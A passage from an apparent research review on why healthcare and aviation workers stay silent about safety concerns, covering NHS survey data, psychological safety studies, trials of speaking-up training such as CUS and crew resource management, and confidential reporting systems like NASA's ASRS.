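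But 78.9 per cent had also shared a concern with a supervisor or colleague at least once, which means many trainees had done both. The overlap is clearest for rule-breaking: 488 trainees had noticed a professional ignoring important safety rules, 457 had warned somebody about it, and 312 had avoided doing so. If they answered consistently, at least 281 had both given a warning and avoided one within four weeks. For most of these trainees, silence depended on the occasion.

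The trainees' figures can't be compared directly with the airline crews', because Bienefeld and Grote's "half" is a share of situations, while the 37.9 per cent is a share of people who had been silent at least once.

The annual staff survey of England's National Health Service asks a much larger group what they think would happen if they spoke up. The NHS (2026) published the latest results in March, based on replies from 751,088 people at 206 trusts, the bodies that run NHS hospitals and other services. The table shows the percentage who agreed with each statement.

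| Statement | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice | 75.2 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| I am confident my organisation would address such a concern | 59.5 | 56.8 | 55.5 |
| I feel safe to speak up about anything that concerns me | 62.1 | 61.8 | 60.3 |
| I am confident my organisation would address that concern | 49.8 | 49.5 | 47.6 |

All four figures for 2025 are the lowest in five years. A third of staff had seen an error, near miss or incident in the previous month that could have hurt someone. Confidence in speaking up varies by workplace and profession. In 2025, 70 per cent of staff at community trusts felt safe to speak up about anything, compared with 54 per cent at ambulance trusts. According to the Nuffield Trust's *Safety culture in the NHS*, 81 per cent of nurses and midwives felt secure raising unsafe practice in 2024,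 about ten percentage points above the average for all staff.

### Fear and futility

People give two main reasons for staying silent. They fear being punished, getting a reputation as a troublemaker or souring a relationship, and they believe that speaking up won't change anything. Protecting people who speak up addresses the fear, but they will still think it is futile unless someone acts on what they say.

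In the NHS figures, more staff doubt that raising a concern will lead to action than fear raising one. The gap between the first two rows of the table means that at least 15 per cent of staff would feel secure raising unsafe practice but aren't confident that anyone would deal with it. The National Guardian's Office, which supports the speak-up guardians in NHS trusts, saw the same pattern in the 2024 results and called it an "action gap". It warned that many workers will stop speaking up if they keep seeing no action.

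Patient Safety Learning (2026), a charity, reads the figures as evidence that fear of speaking up persists, and points out that over 200,000 respondents did not agree that they would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe practice. But that group includes people who neither agreed nor disagreed, some of whom may be office staff who never see clinical practice. The survey also does not measure whether people have kept a concern to themselves, so doubt that anything will be done could be more common than fear and still keep fewer people silent.

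When researchers ask staff directly why they stay silent, staff tend to cite fear. The crews Bienefeld and Grote surveyed mainly cited damage to relationships, punishment and operational pressure. The reasons differed by job, according to a HuffPost report on the survey. First officers worried about being labelled troublemakers or upsetting the captain, flight attendants about punishment, and pursers also about delays and passengers' comfort. Even captains said they sometimes held back to protect their relationship with the rest of the crew.

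The most common barrier among the trainees was fear of a negative reaction from staff or teachers, which 39 per cent said held them back moderately or completely. A third said the same of not knowing how best to phrase a concern. However, the eight barriers Carrillo and colleagues listed did not include the belief that speaking up would change nothing. Trainees also move on after a placement, so they may care less than permanent staff about whether a ward improves.

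In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin asked 40 employees to explain in their own words why they stayed silent. The employees most often mentioned fear of being labelled or viewed negatively, followed closely by the belief that speaking up would be futile. Their silence concerned many kinds of workplace problems, few of them physically dangerous.

The evidence doesn't settle whether fear or futility is the stronger reason for silence, and the answer probably depends on the kind of concern. A nurse who tells a surgeon he is about to cut on the wrong side will know within seconds whether it worked, but she risks his reaction, so fear should matter more. A nurse who thinks her ward has too few staff needs help from people she rarely meets, who may take months to answer, so futility should matter more. It apparently did for John Miller, the Marshall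 engineer whose early warnings about the O-rings led nowhere.

Two other results from the NHS survey fit this reading. About 68 per cent of staff say their immediate manager takes effective action to help with problems they face, while 48 per cent expect the organisation to address a concern. Similarly, 67 per cent say their organisation acts to prevent a repeat when somebody reports an error or near miss, but only 55 per cent expect it to deal with a concern about unsafe practice. These comparisons are rough because the questions differ in wording as well as subject. They suggest that staff trust their own manager more than the levels above, and expect more response to something that has already gone wrong than to a warning.

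Fear and a sense of futility also reinforce each other. Someone who would put up with a week of awkwardness for a one in four chance of fixing a problem may not do so for a one in twenty chance. A hospital could therefore make speaking up less unpleasant and still hear few concerns, because staff who doubt it will help may not accept even mild awkwardness.

Kim, Nishino and colleagues (2024), in *What inhibits "speaking up" for patient safety among healthcare workers?*, used separate scales to measure psychological safety and resignation, which is close to futility, among 474 staff at a Malaysian hospital. Staff with managerial roles were more resigned than their juniors, at 4.55 against 4.06 on a seven-point scale, yet they spoke up more often. A matron who has raised the same problem for years may well expect little to change but raise it again because she has little to fear. Staff in emergency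 and intensive care felt less psychologically safe than those on medical and surgical wards, were more resigned and spoke up less, which is worrying because a delay of minutes can kill in those departments.

### Better teams that reported more errors

As a doctoral student at Harvard in the 1990s, Amy Edmondson joined a study of medication errors in two hospitals. Investigators read patients' charts and asked nurses and pharmacists about mistakes, while Edmondson surveyed the staff of eight units about how well they worked together. She expected the better teams to make fewer errors, but *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) reported that units with better working relationships and more supportive nurse managers had higher error rates. This result led her to psychological safety, which she did much to establish as a research subject.

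Edmondson suspected that the better teams were simply more willing to talk about their mistakes. She sent a research assistant to observe the units and interview staff without telling him the units' error rates or survey results. He ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and this ranking matched the order of the error rates almost exactly. Nurses in the most open units treated errors as a normal risk of the work that everybody had to know about, while those in the most closed units described being blamed and scolded.

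Edmondson found that open teams had more errors on record, probably because they were more willing to report them. The assistant who studied the teams did not know the error results, which makes this explanation more convincing than one invented afterwards. But the study covered only eight units, and nobody knew how many errors each had really made. A unit whose patients need many drugs has more chances to make a mistake, and the pressure might also bring its staff closer together. Edmondson therefore could not show that open teams made fewer errors, or even the same number. Still, a manager can't assume that a ward with few reported errors is safe.

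In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Edmondson, who had previously studied hospitals, examined 51 teams at a furniture manufacturer. She asked, for example, whether teammates held mistakes against one another. Teams that felt safer were more likely to ask for help, discuss errors and seek feedback, and teams that did these things tended to perform better.

She returned to hospitals for *Speaking Up in the Operating Room* (2003), which followed 16 heart surgery teams as they learned a less invasive technique. In the usual operation, a surgeon clamps the main artery where everyone can see it. In the new one, a balloon threaded up from the groin blocks the artery from inside, and the surgeon relies on colleagues watching pressure readings and ultrasound to say if the balloon has moved. Teams whose members found it easier to speak up adopted the technique more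 successfully. The most effective surgeons explained why the change was worth the trouble and played down differences in status.

Success may also have made people feel freer to talk, or led them to remember the team as more open than it was. But the heart surgeons had far more time to earn trust than the friendly consultants in the anaesthesia simulations, because they worked with the same people for months.

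### Status and inclusive leaders

Nembhard and Edmondson (2006), in *Making It Safe*, surveyed staff in 23 intensive care units for newborn babies. Doctors felt the most psychological safety, nurses less, and respiratory therapists the least, which matches the order of their professional status. The gap was narrower in units where staff rated the leading doctors as more inclusive, meaning that those doctors invited and appreciated others' contributions. Staff in units with more psychological safety also put more effort into improving how the unit worked.

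The same people rated their leaders and their own sense of safety, so a nurse's general contentment may have raised both scores. Nembhard and Edmondson also measured effort on improvement projects, and a unit can work hard on these without anyone telling a consultant that he is wrong.

The Malaysian survey may not contradict them, although nurses there had about twice the odds of doctors of speaking up often. The nurses also noticed more problems, scoring 3.36 on a five-point scale of how often they had concerns, compared with 2.76 for doctors, and they reported holding back at least as often. People with more concerns can both raise more and keep more to themselves. The questionnaire that Kim and colleagues used also counts warnings to any colleague, including a nurse correcting another nurse's hand hygiene. Status would probably matter more if the question were only about warnings to doctors.

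### Untested rules about speaking up

In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), Detert and Edmondson asked why people stay silent even when their current boss has given them no reason to. They interviewed employees of a large technology company and then ran surveys elsewhere. They concluded that people learn general beliefs about when speaking up is unwise from earlier bosses and childhood authority figures, then apply them to each new boss without checking whether they fit. They identified five of these beliefs, most of which match cases from the inquiries, recordings and simulations.

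| Belief | A case that fits |
|---|---|
| Criticising a plan insults the boss who made it | On Flight 173, pressing the point about fuel meant questioning the captain's decision to keep circling |
| You need solid data or a solution first | Boisjoly, pressed to quantify the danger of cold O-rings, said he couldn't |
| Never go over your boss's head | Rocha left his e-mail about Columbia unsent because he didn't want to jump the chain of command |
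| Never embarrass your boss in public | No Thiokol engineer answered when Reinartz asked whether anybody disagreed |
| Speaking up damages your career | A trainee obstetrician thought that challenging a senior on a real ward could cost a job |

Nobody asked most of these people about their beliefs, so the cases only illustrate the theory. But the theory helps explain why participants stayed silent in Noort and colleagues' plank experiments, where they had no boss to fear.

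The beliefs last because staff who stay silent never test them. A first officer who assumes that captains resent correction, and so never corrects one, won't find out that a captain would have thanked him. The cockpit transcripts from high power distance countries suggest that crew members there may make the same mistake.

Some of the beliefs are accurate, though. Marshall's managers did want numbers from Thiokol. In *The ideal-reality gap*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 nurse managers at a hospital in Jiangsu, China, who all valued speaking up. But one said that "simply complaining about issues" was not constructive, and another that criticism must not be accusatory or emotional. A nurse there who thinks she needs a polished case before speaking up is right about her managers. That may be tolerable for a long-running concern, which leaves time to prepare, but she has no time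 to find the right tone when a patient is about to get the wrong drug.

In the surveys, people who held these beliefs more strongly reported more silence, even after Detert and Edmondson controlled for other known influences. The beliefs may cause the silence, as they argue, but years of keeping quiet could also lead people to believe that speaking up would have been foolish, because that belief justifies their silence.

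### Person, team and organisation

*The Behavioural Nature of Safety Voice* reviews 48 publications and lists 256 factors that they link to speaking up or staying silent. *Classification of influencing factors of speaking-up behaviour in hospitals*, by van Dongen, Guldenmund and colleagues (2024), reviews 45 articles and sorts the factors into four groups. Individual factors appeared in 64 per cent of the articles, organisational factors in 58 per cent, relationships in 47 per cent and the immediate situation in 42 per cent. These figures show how often researchers wrote about each kind of factor, not how many staff it silences. Interviewing staff one at a time is likely to turn up personal reasons, which may partly explain why individual factors appeared most often.

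Among individual factors, knowledge and experience matter as much as courage. In the Malaysian hospital, staff with ten or more years of service had almost three times the odds of speaking up often as those with less than two. Wiener, an aviation researcher at the University of Miami, and a colleague found that flight attendants hesitated to take safety information to the pilots because they feared a rebuke and doubted whether what they had seen was accurate or important. Some also misunderstood the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation with pilots during take-off and landing but allows safety warnings.

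People may also assume that whoever is in charge already knows. In March 1989 an Air Ontario jet tried to take off from Dryden, Ontario, with snow on its wings and crashed, killing 24 people. A flight attendant and two airline captains travelling as passengers had seen the snow, but none of them told the pilots. The captains were not junior to the pilots and had little to fear from them. Some of Hofling's nurses had also trusted the doctor's dose because they assumed he knew it was right.

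Team and organisational causes are hard to separate in practice, as a Dutch study of one weekly meeting shows. In *Beyond the individual*, van Dongen, Tresfon and colleagues (2025) interviewed surgeons, nurses, physiotherapists and other staff on a stomach and bowel surgery ward. The staff met from eight to nine to discuss each patient's treatment. The meeting had no agenda, and the surgeons kept the pace fast because they had to finish rounds before other duties at ten.

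Nurses said they had too little time to prepare, and some could not follow the medical discussion or tell when to interrupt. Less experienced nurses sometimes left without knowing what the team had decided, and found it hard to ask. Surgeons got annoyed when nurses arrived late or unprepared, and some said so, but they meant nothing personal by it and thought everyone had room to contribute. Team members who knew one another well found it easier to speak up.

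Van Dongen and colleagues recommend clear goals, less time pressure and steadier teams. A course in assertiveness would not give the nurses time to read their patients' notes, and nobody in this account is a bully. In the Malaysian survey, staff who spent 40 hours or more a week on patient care had about half the odds of speaking up often compared with those who spent fewer than ten, which also suggests that workload matters. But people with lighter clinical loads may also hold different jobs, and the survey can't fully separate the effects of workload and job. The Dutch recommendations come from one ward, and nobody has yet tested them there.

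### What people cannot report

The most serious gap in this research is that people can't report staying silent about a danger they didn't notice. One of the Chinese nurse managers Dong and colleagues interviewed estimated that two-fifths of her 24 nurses spoke up or often gave feedback, but several managers thought that some nurses didn't recognise hazards. Such a nurse would truthfully say on a questionnaire that she had withheld nothing.

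The Malaysian results may contain an example. Staff with less than two years' service scored 2.01 on the five-point scale for withholding concerns, while those with two to five years scored 2.36. The newest staff also reported the fewest concerns of any group. They may have had easier patients, or they may have missed problems that more experienced colleagues would have spotted. A course that teaches nurses to recognise hazards could therefore raise the measured rate of silence, even if it also raises the number of warnings.

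Memory distorts the figures too. People are likely to remember an argument with a surgeon or a silence that ended badly, and to forget doubts they dismissed in a few seconds and silences that didn't matter. Asking only about the past four weeks, as Carrillo and colleagues and Kim and colleagues did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Some people will also hide their silence because it is embarrassing to admit that they saw a patient at risk and said nothing. In the plank experiments, people misreported what they had done a few minutes earlier, even though they had little to be ashamed of.

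People may also give reasons that make them look better. Answering "Nobody would have listened" blames management, and answering "I was afraid" makes the silence understandable. Few people will write that they said nothing because they were tired and wanted to go home.

The people who answer do not represent all staff. About half of the NHS staff who received the survey returned it. Those who think that nothing ever changes have little reason to respond, so the survey may understate how many people feel this way. It also misses anyone who resigned or was dismissed after raising a concern, although their colleagues' answers may reflect what happened to them.

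## Trials of training and speaking-up rules

Hospitals have mostly responded to staff staying silent by teaching them what to say. A course costs less than extra staff, and set wording helps people who aren't sure how to phrase a concern, as was the case for a third of Carrillo and colleagues' trainees. Researchers usually test a course by staging an error afterwards.

### What the courses teach

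A speaker using CUS first says they are "concerned", then that they are "uncomfortable", and then that there is a "safety issue". According to the *Tool* page on CUS from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), the speaker explains why they are uncomfortable and how the concern relates to safety, and notifies a supervisor if nobody acknowledges it. AHRQ compares these signal words to "danger" and "caution" on warning signs. The words only work if the listener recognises them, so both the surgeon and the nurse need to know them.

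The two-challenge rule covers what to do when a warning gets no response. In *Video Transcript*, a talk for the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, Guttman traces it to the army's aviation manual. Under the manual's rule, a crew member who has challenged an unsafe action twice without a response may take over the other person's critical duties. AHRQ's milder version for hospitals asks staff to voice the concern at least twice, then go to a supervisor and, if necessary, further up the chain of command.

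Unlike a co-pilot, who has controls and a licence to use them, a student nurse can't take over an operation. KevinMD (2013), a medical blog, noted that doctors may disagree about whether even a trainee doctor should take over from a supervisor, and suggested calling in another senior instead. That only helps if the other senior can get there in time. AHRQ also requires the person challenged to acknowledge the concern. If anyone on the team calls a halt over an essential safety breach, work must stop immediately.

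Suppose an anaesthetist is making a third attempt to put a breathing tube into a patient whose oxygen level is falling. The respiratory therapist wants him to stop and give the patient oxygen through a mask.

| Step | What the therapist says or does | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|
| Before CUS | "She's at 88 per cent." | A reading that he could see for himself |
| Concerned | "I'm concerned. She's at 88 and dropping." | The therapist thinks the reading matters |
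| Uncomfortable | "I'm uncomfortable with another attempt while she's this low." | What he is doing is the problem |
| Safety issue | "This is a safety issue. Please stop and let me give her oxygen." | A signal word, and a request |
| Chain of command | Calls a second anaesthetist into the room | Someone with the authority to overrule him |

CUS, as AHRQ describes it, has no step for saying what should happen next, so the request in the fourth row is an addition. The request matters because Pettit never asked his captain to stop the take-off on Air Florida Flight 90. The Society of Hospital Medicine (2025) also recommends ARCC, in which staff ask a question, request a change, state a concern and then use the chain of command. ARCC includes a request, but it starts with a question, which a busy senior colleague can easily dismiss.

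Going through either ladder step by step takes time. In a simulation of this emergency, students who made three firm challenges took well over a minute on average. Someone who sees a colleague about to inject the wrong drug should skip the lower steps and say "stop".

### Trials that measured behaviour

The clearest negative result comes from a trial of experienced doctors. In *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart (2015) randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthesiologists from five Boston institutions to take a 50-minute workshop either before or after a simulated operation. During the operation, a surgeon, a circulating nurse and a fellow anaesthesiologist each gave them a reason to object. Those who had already taken the workshop were no better at speaking up in any of the three events than those who had not.

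*A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) reports that only a quarter of the participants spoke up to the fellow anaesthesiologist. If the workshop had raised that share to half, a trial of this size would have had only about a 60% chance of detecting the change. The trial could therefore have missed a useful effect, but probably not a very large one.

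Participants in Raemer and colleagues' study most often said they stayed silent because they were unsure about the issue. A script can't make a doctor more certain that the surgeon is wrong. Participants also listed having a script among the things that helped, but the group that had just learned one spoke up no more than the other group.

Pian-Smith and colleagues had a better result with anaesthesia trainees in *Teaching Residents the Two-Challenge Rule* (2009). The trainees went through a simulated case, learned the rule in the discussion afterwards, and challenged senior doctors more in a second case. O'Donovan and McAuliffe report that the researchers had expected much higher scores, because they had told the trainees they would have chances to practise speaking up. In both this study and Raemer and colleagues' trial, participants were less likely to speak up to the circulating nurse,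 who doesn't outrank them, so fear of the boss wasn't the only obstacle, as in the plank experiments.

Pian-Smith and colleagues compared trainees only with their own earlier performance, so some of the gain may have come from having just encountered a staged mistake. *Training novice anaesthesiology trainees to speak up for patient safety* (2019) has the same weakness. Twenty-two beginners went through four scenarios during a week-long simulation course, and their speaking-up scores rose over the week, but they were also learning anaesthesia and getting used to simulations. A randomly chosen half had an extra taught session on speaking up, and their scores rose no more than the others'.

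Oner, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation-Based Education to Train Learners to "Speak Up" in the Clinical Environment*, came closest to testing behaviour at work. They taught 70 maternity nurses to recognise abnormal vital signs, then randomly assigned them to practise either CUS and the two-challenge rule or a method for handing patients over. Later, in a staged encounter that the nurses thought was real, each nurse came across a patient with abnormal vital signs on her own unit and had to decide whether to keep raising her concern.

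On a five-point scale, the nurses trained to speak up averaged 2.00 and the others 1.65, a gap that could be due to chance. Results differed between units. On the postpartum unit, which cares for mothers after birth, trained nurses scored 1.97 and untrained nurses 1.25, close to the lowest score, which means saying nothing. Labour and delivery nurses scored 2.06 with the training and 2.29 without it. Oner and colleagues doubt that the postpartum gain matters clinically. On the similar scale that Violato and colleagues use, a score of 2 means a vague remark, so the training may have moved postpartum nurses from saying nothing to hinting.

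### One trial, two schools

After their obedience experiment, Violato and colleagues ran a randomized trial with second-year respiratory therapy students at two technical institutes in Alberta. All the students had classroom teaching that included CUS. About half also played an online simulation, which they could complete only by using CUS to persuade a doctor to treat an asthma patient properly.

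A few weeks later, each student faced much the same scene as in the earlier experiment, with an anaesthetist who ignored objections. To succeed, a student had to make three explicit, direct challenges within about three minutes. Of the students who had played the simulation, 18 of 23 (78 per cent) succeeded, compared with 19 of 27 (70 per cent) who hadn't. With so few students, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 16 percentage points to a gain of about 32.

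Results differed far more between the schools than between the groups. At the Southern Alberta Institute of Technology, 19 of 20 students succeeded, compared with 18 of 30 at the Northern Alberta Institute of Technology. Staff told the researchers that one instructor at the southern school had made students practise challenging authority from the start of the programme. The researchers found no such instructor at the northern school, and concluded that speaking up needs continuing mentorship.

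Mentorship is a reasonable guess at what explains the gap between the two schools, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and the schools could differ in many other ways. The gap isn't explained by gentler acting in the role of the anaesthetist. *Analysis Methods, Preprocessing, and Results*, the trial's supplement, rates how domineering the actors were, and two at the southern school scored slightly higher than one at the northern school.

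Months later, 34 of the students returned for a different scenario. While they checked a ventilator, a doctor inserting a line into an artery wore the wrong gloves, laid the line on a pad that wasn't sterile and finally took it out of a rubbish bin to reuse it. Nineteen students got him to stop, but 25 of them had succeeded with the anaesthetist in the earlier scenario. Only five students identified the gloves as a breach, six identified the pad and 15 identified the bin.

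In the discussions afterwards, students who had said nothing could usually explain why each breach was dangerous, but insisted that they hadn't seen it, even though some had been looking straight at the doctor. Like the first officer at Hartford, they had no concern to voice. Only three students used any part of CUS.

The supplement describes the drop in success as statistically significant, but its table doesn't support this. Nine students succeeded only in the first scenario and three only in the second, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in seven. The two scenarios also involved different dangers, so comparing them can't show whether students had forgotten their training.

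### Why the results differ

The results may have differed because the trainees did. Beginners have fewer habits to unlearn, and the improvements appeared among anaesthesia trainees and among the postpartum nurses, who said little without training. The labour nurses already spoke up more, and nearly all of the southern students succeeded, so both groups had less room to improve. But Raemer and colleagues' workshop made no clear difference, even though only a quarter of the anaesthesiologists challenged their colleague, which left plenty of room for improvement.

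Training also varies widely in length. *Systematically analyzing behavior change techniques used in 44 interventions*, a 2025 review of ways to reduce rudeness and bullying among healthcare staff, includes one course that took 45 minutes and another that met daily for ten days. A week of practice may well do more than a 50-minute workshop, but Pian-Smith and colleagues got their improvement from a discussion between two scenarios, so a short course can change behaviour at least briefly.

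Some courses may look more effective than they are because their effects were tested so soon. Pian-Smith and colleagues tested trainees right after teaching them, and the novices' four scenarios all took place within one week. Nobody knows how much of either gain would last after a few months on the wards. Forgetting can't explain Raemer and colleagues' result, though, because their participants faced the staged problems during the same course as the workshop.

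Study design probably explains as much as any of these. The two studies in which anaesthesia trainees improved had no untrained comparison group, while the trials by Raemer, Oner and Violato did, and none found an overall benefit. The extra taught session for novices, the only randomly assigned part of that study, didn't improve behaviour either.

Two randomized trials found a benefit. Thomas and colleagues taught teamwork as part of a course on resuscitating newborn babies, and in a simulated resuscitation the trained group asked more questions, shared more information and were more assertive. Weiss and colleagues, whose trial is described in a review by Jones, Blake and colleagues (2021), *Interventions promoting employee “speaking-up” within healthcare workplaces*, compared assertiveness training with general team training for anaesthesia staff. Both doctors and nurses spoke up more after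 the assertiveness training. Training can work, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from studies without a comparison group.

### Crew resource management

Airlines have trained crews to challenge one another for much longer than hospitals have, and pilots take refresher courses throughout their careers. Salas, Burke and colleagues (2001), in *Team Training in the Skies*, reviewed 58 published accounts of crew resource management (CRM) training. Participants generally liked the courses, learned from them and behaved more as their instructors wanted, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether flying had become safer. Salas and colleagues reviewed 28 more accounts in 2006, this time including medicine, shipping and offshore oil, and found mixed results.

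In *Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness*, O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues (2008) pooled 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. That is a small number of evaluations, given that airlines around the world had been running this training for a quarter of a century. Organisations that evaluate their courses carefully may also run better ones, in which case the average course has smaller effects than these.

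Helmreich and colleagues, in their 1999 history of crew resource management, doubted that anyone could judge the training by the accident rate, because accidents are so rare and courses so varied. An airline with half a million flights a year and one serious accident per million flights would expect five accidents in ten years. If training halved the risk, the airline would expect two or three, but either number could easily occur by chance.

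They relied instead on pilots' attitudes and on observers who watched crews during ordinary flights. The observers saw better teamwork where airlines combined CRM with simulator practice and regular refreshers. But a small minority of pilots rejected the training, and support for its ideas faded over the years even with refreshers. It is unclear from cockpit recordings whether the training led crews to speak up more, since warnings became a smaller share of cockpit conversation after 1981.

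### What each outcome can establish

Studies of training measure very different outcomes, and a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on another. O'Donovan and McAuliffe describe several of the examples below.

| Outcome | Example | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the course | After one course, 78 per cent felt better able to question authority | Staff valued it | Whether they will question anyone |
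| Attitude | New doctors became more positive about speaking up to seniors | Their views changed, at least for a while | Whether their behaviour changed; in a later exercise it hadn't |
| Behaviour in a simulation | Pian-Smith's trainees challenged seniors more | People can object when they expect a test | Whether they will on an ordinary shift |
| Behaviour in an apparently real case | Oner's postpartum nurses spoke up more | People use the skill at work | Whether anyone listens |
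| Reports of concerns | Reports of unprofessional behaviour rose for three years | People report more, or there is more to report | Which of the two it is |
| Harm | Deaths after surgery | Patients do better | Which part of a programme helped |

The results for the new doctors in the second row are a poor test of whether attitudes lead to action. According to Jones and colleagues, the exercise that measured their behaviour involved breaking bad news to patients or relatives, which is quite different from contradicting a consultant.

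Training can also raise confidence without making it easier to speak up to superiors. After a patient safety course in South Korea, medical students felt more confident about raising colleagues' errors but still had little confidence about raising senior doctors' errors. Nursing students in the United States gained confidence in speaking up in general but found it just as hard with people who had authority over them. In both groups, an average confidence score could rise without showing this difference.

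Behaviour scores have their own bias, because the usual scales rank direct challenges above hints. In *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, a 2024 simulation study involving childbirth, the main reason junior staff gave for challenging a leader weakly or not at all was that the patient was awake and could hear. A coder would give them lower scores, even though they may have been trying to avoid upsetting the patient. But if the leader misses a hint, the patient remains in danger.

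Very few courses have tested people by making them speak up in real life. One American medical school required students on hospital placements to try to correct or improve at least one situation. All of them did, but 86 per cent found it difficult and 12 reported negative reactions. Jones and colleagues question whether this requirement was ethical and say the account of the exercise doesn't adequately explain how the school protected the students.

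### What the reviews conclude

Jones and colleagues found 34 studies of ways to encourage healthcare staff to speak up, and most had inconclusive results. The great majority measured people's perceptions or their behaviour in a classroom or simulation. Most were small local projects, and few built on earlier ones. O'Donovan and McAuliffe reviewed 14 interventions, found mixed results, and doubted that education alone could change such ingrained behaviour.

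Reviews limited to assertiveness training are more favourable. Omura, Maguire and Levett-Jones (2017), in *The effectiveness of assertiveness communication training programs for healthcare professionals and students*, judged it effective for nurses and medical trainees. The most recent meta-analysis appears to be *Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up* (Chen, Wu and Kang, 2023), which pooled 11 studies. Nurses spoke up more after training, but their attitudes and confidence didn't improve significantly. The new doctors showed the reverse pattern, so changes in behaviour can't be inferred from changes in attitudes and confidence, or vice versa. The meta-analysis also found that courses needed structured content, several teaching methods and enough time to produce a significant improvement.

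Nearly all of this training is for the person who speaks, although several of the studies that Jones and colleagues reviewed suggest that its success depends on the listener. One project set up staff forums at 25 sites so that people could raise problems safely. At seven of them, a doctor or manager refused to give up control of the agenda or suppressed criticism, and staff stopped trying. Elsewhere, hospital executives visited wards to hear concerns. In one evaluation, the hospital resolved 96 per cent of the issues that staff raised on these visits. In others, executives promised to act and didn't, which made staff less willing to take part in later schemes.

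### Whether patients come to less harm

No randomized trial appears to have shown that training staff to speak up reduces patient deaths or injuries. Omura and colleagues found no study measuring the direct effect of assertiveness training on patients. In the introduction to their review of courses for nurses, Lee, De Gagne and colleagues (2022) also described the evidence on patient safety as limited. González-Sanz (2026), reviewing simulation training for nursing students, still called for researchers to develop standard measures of patient safety outcomes.

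A few studies without random assignment suggest that training and culture programmes may make hospitals safer. After one of the courses that O'Donovan and McAuliffe reviewed, the hospital recorded far fewer near misses and serious events that called for a formal investigation. But these counts depend on what staff report, and Edmondson's drug-error study showed how misleading that can be. A study of a culture programme at ten American hospitals avoided this problem by measuring death rates, which fell further in the six hospitals where the culture improved than in the four where it didn't. However, the researchers sorted the hospitals by how well the programme had gone, and a well-run hospital might have improved its culture and death rate without it.

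The strongest evidence of this kind comes from the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans. It taught surgical teams to challenge one another over safety risks and to use checklists in briefings before operations and debriefings after them. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) compared 74 trained hospitals with 34 not yet trained, covering 182,409 operations. The death rate fell by 18 per cent in the trained hospitals and by 7 per cent in the others. The longer a hospital had been in the programme, the more its death rate fell.

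The trained hospitals started with 17 deaths per 1,000 operations and the untrained hospitals with 15, and both groups finished at 14. Hospitals with an unusually bad year tend to improve the next year anyway, so some of the extra fall in the trained group may be a return to normal. The trained group still had a larger fall when matched with similar untrained hospitals, so a return to normal is less likely to be the whole explanation. Even if the programme did save lives, checklists and briefings may have done so without anyone contradicting a surgeon.

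A randomized trial of a similar programme found no benefit. Nielsen, Goldman and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Teamwork Training on Adverse Outcomes and Process of Care in Labor and Delivery*, assigned 15 hospitals to give their maternity staff a course based on CRM either straight away or later. The share of deliveries in which the mother or baby came to harm fell from 9.0 to 8.3 per cent in the trained hospitals and from 9.4 to 7.2 per cent in the others. Trained teams started emergency caesareans sooner, about 21 minutes after the decision compared with 33 for untrained teams, but this was the only difference among 11 such measures and could be luck.

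The smaller trials, such as Oner and colleagues' trial of 70 nurses, could not have detected a change in deaths. A trial would need about 27,000 operations in each group to have a good chance of showing a fall from 17 to 14 deaths per 1,000, and more if it assigned whole hospitals to each group.

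## Confidential reporting systems and formal dissent procedures

Training can help someone press a concern, but the listener may still reject it, as Thiokol's managers rejected Boisjoly's. Many organisations therefore offer a formal route past the immediate superior. Some routes lead to an outside body that keeps the reporter's name secret, while others require a senior manager to answer an objection. The effectiveness of either kind depends on who hears the concern, whether that person can stop the work, and whether the reporter learns the result.

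| Route | Who hears the concern | Can they stop the work? | Does the reporter learn the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Analysts working for NASA | No, they can only alert someone who can | No individual reply |
| Hospital incident report | The hospital's own safety staff and managers | Often, but usually after the event | Depends on the hospital |
| Freedom to Speak Up Guardian (England) | A colleague appointed to the role | No, the guardian takes it to managers | Yes, in principle |
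| Nurses' escalation pathway (one US hospital) | Senior doctors, by telephone | Yes, if they answer in time | Usually at once |
| Differing professional opinion (US nuclear regulator) | A review panel, then a senior manager | The manager can change the agency's position | Yes, with reasons |
| Formal dissent at NASA | Successively senior managers | Yes | Yes |

### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

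NASA's reporting system grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 in December 1974. The crew misunderstood a clearance on their approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United told its own pilots about the incident, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

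The FAA started a reporting programme the following May, but pilots had good reason not to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), the FAA recognised that this enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. It therefore asked NASA, which can't punish pilots, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA funded the system, which opened in April 1976.

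NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the agency handles safety reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others write in online or by post, with their name and address on a strip at the top of the form. Two analysts, usually with long careers in aviation, read each report within five working days. If it describes a hazard such as a faulty navigation aid, they can send an alert, without names, to an organisation that can fix it. They pick some reports for fuller analysis and may telephone the reporter with questions. NASA then sends the strip back to the reporter, deletes anything else that could identify them and destroys the original report. It puts a coded version of each fully analysed report in a public database. Because NASA no longer knows who wrote each report, it can't tell reporters what came of it.

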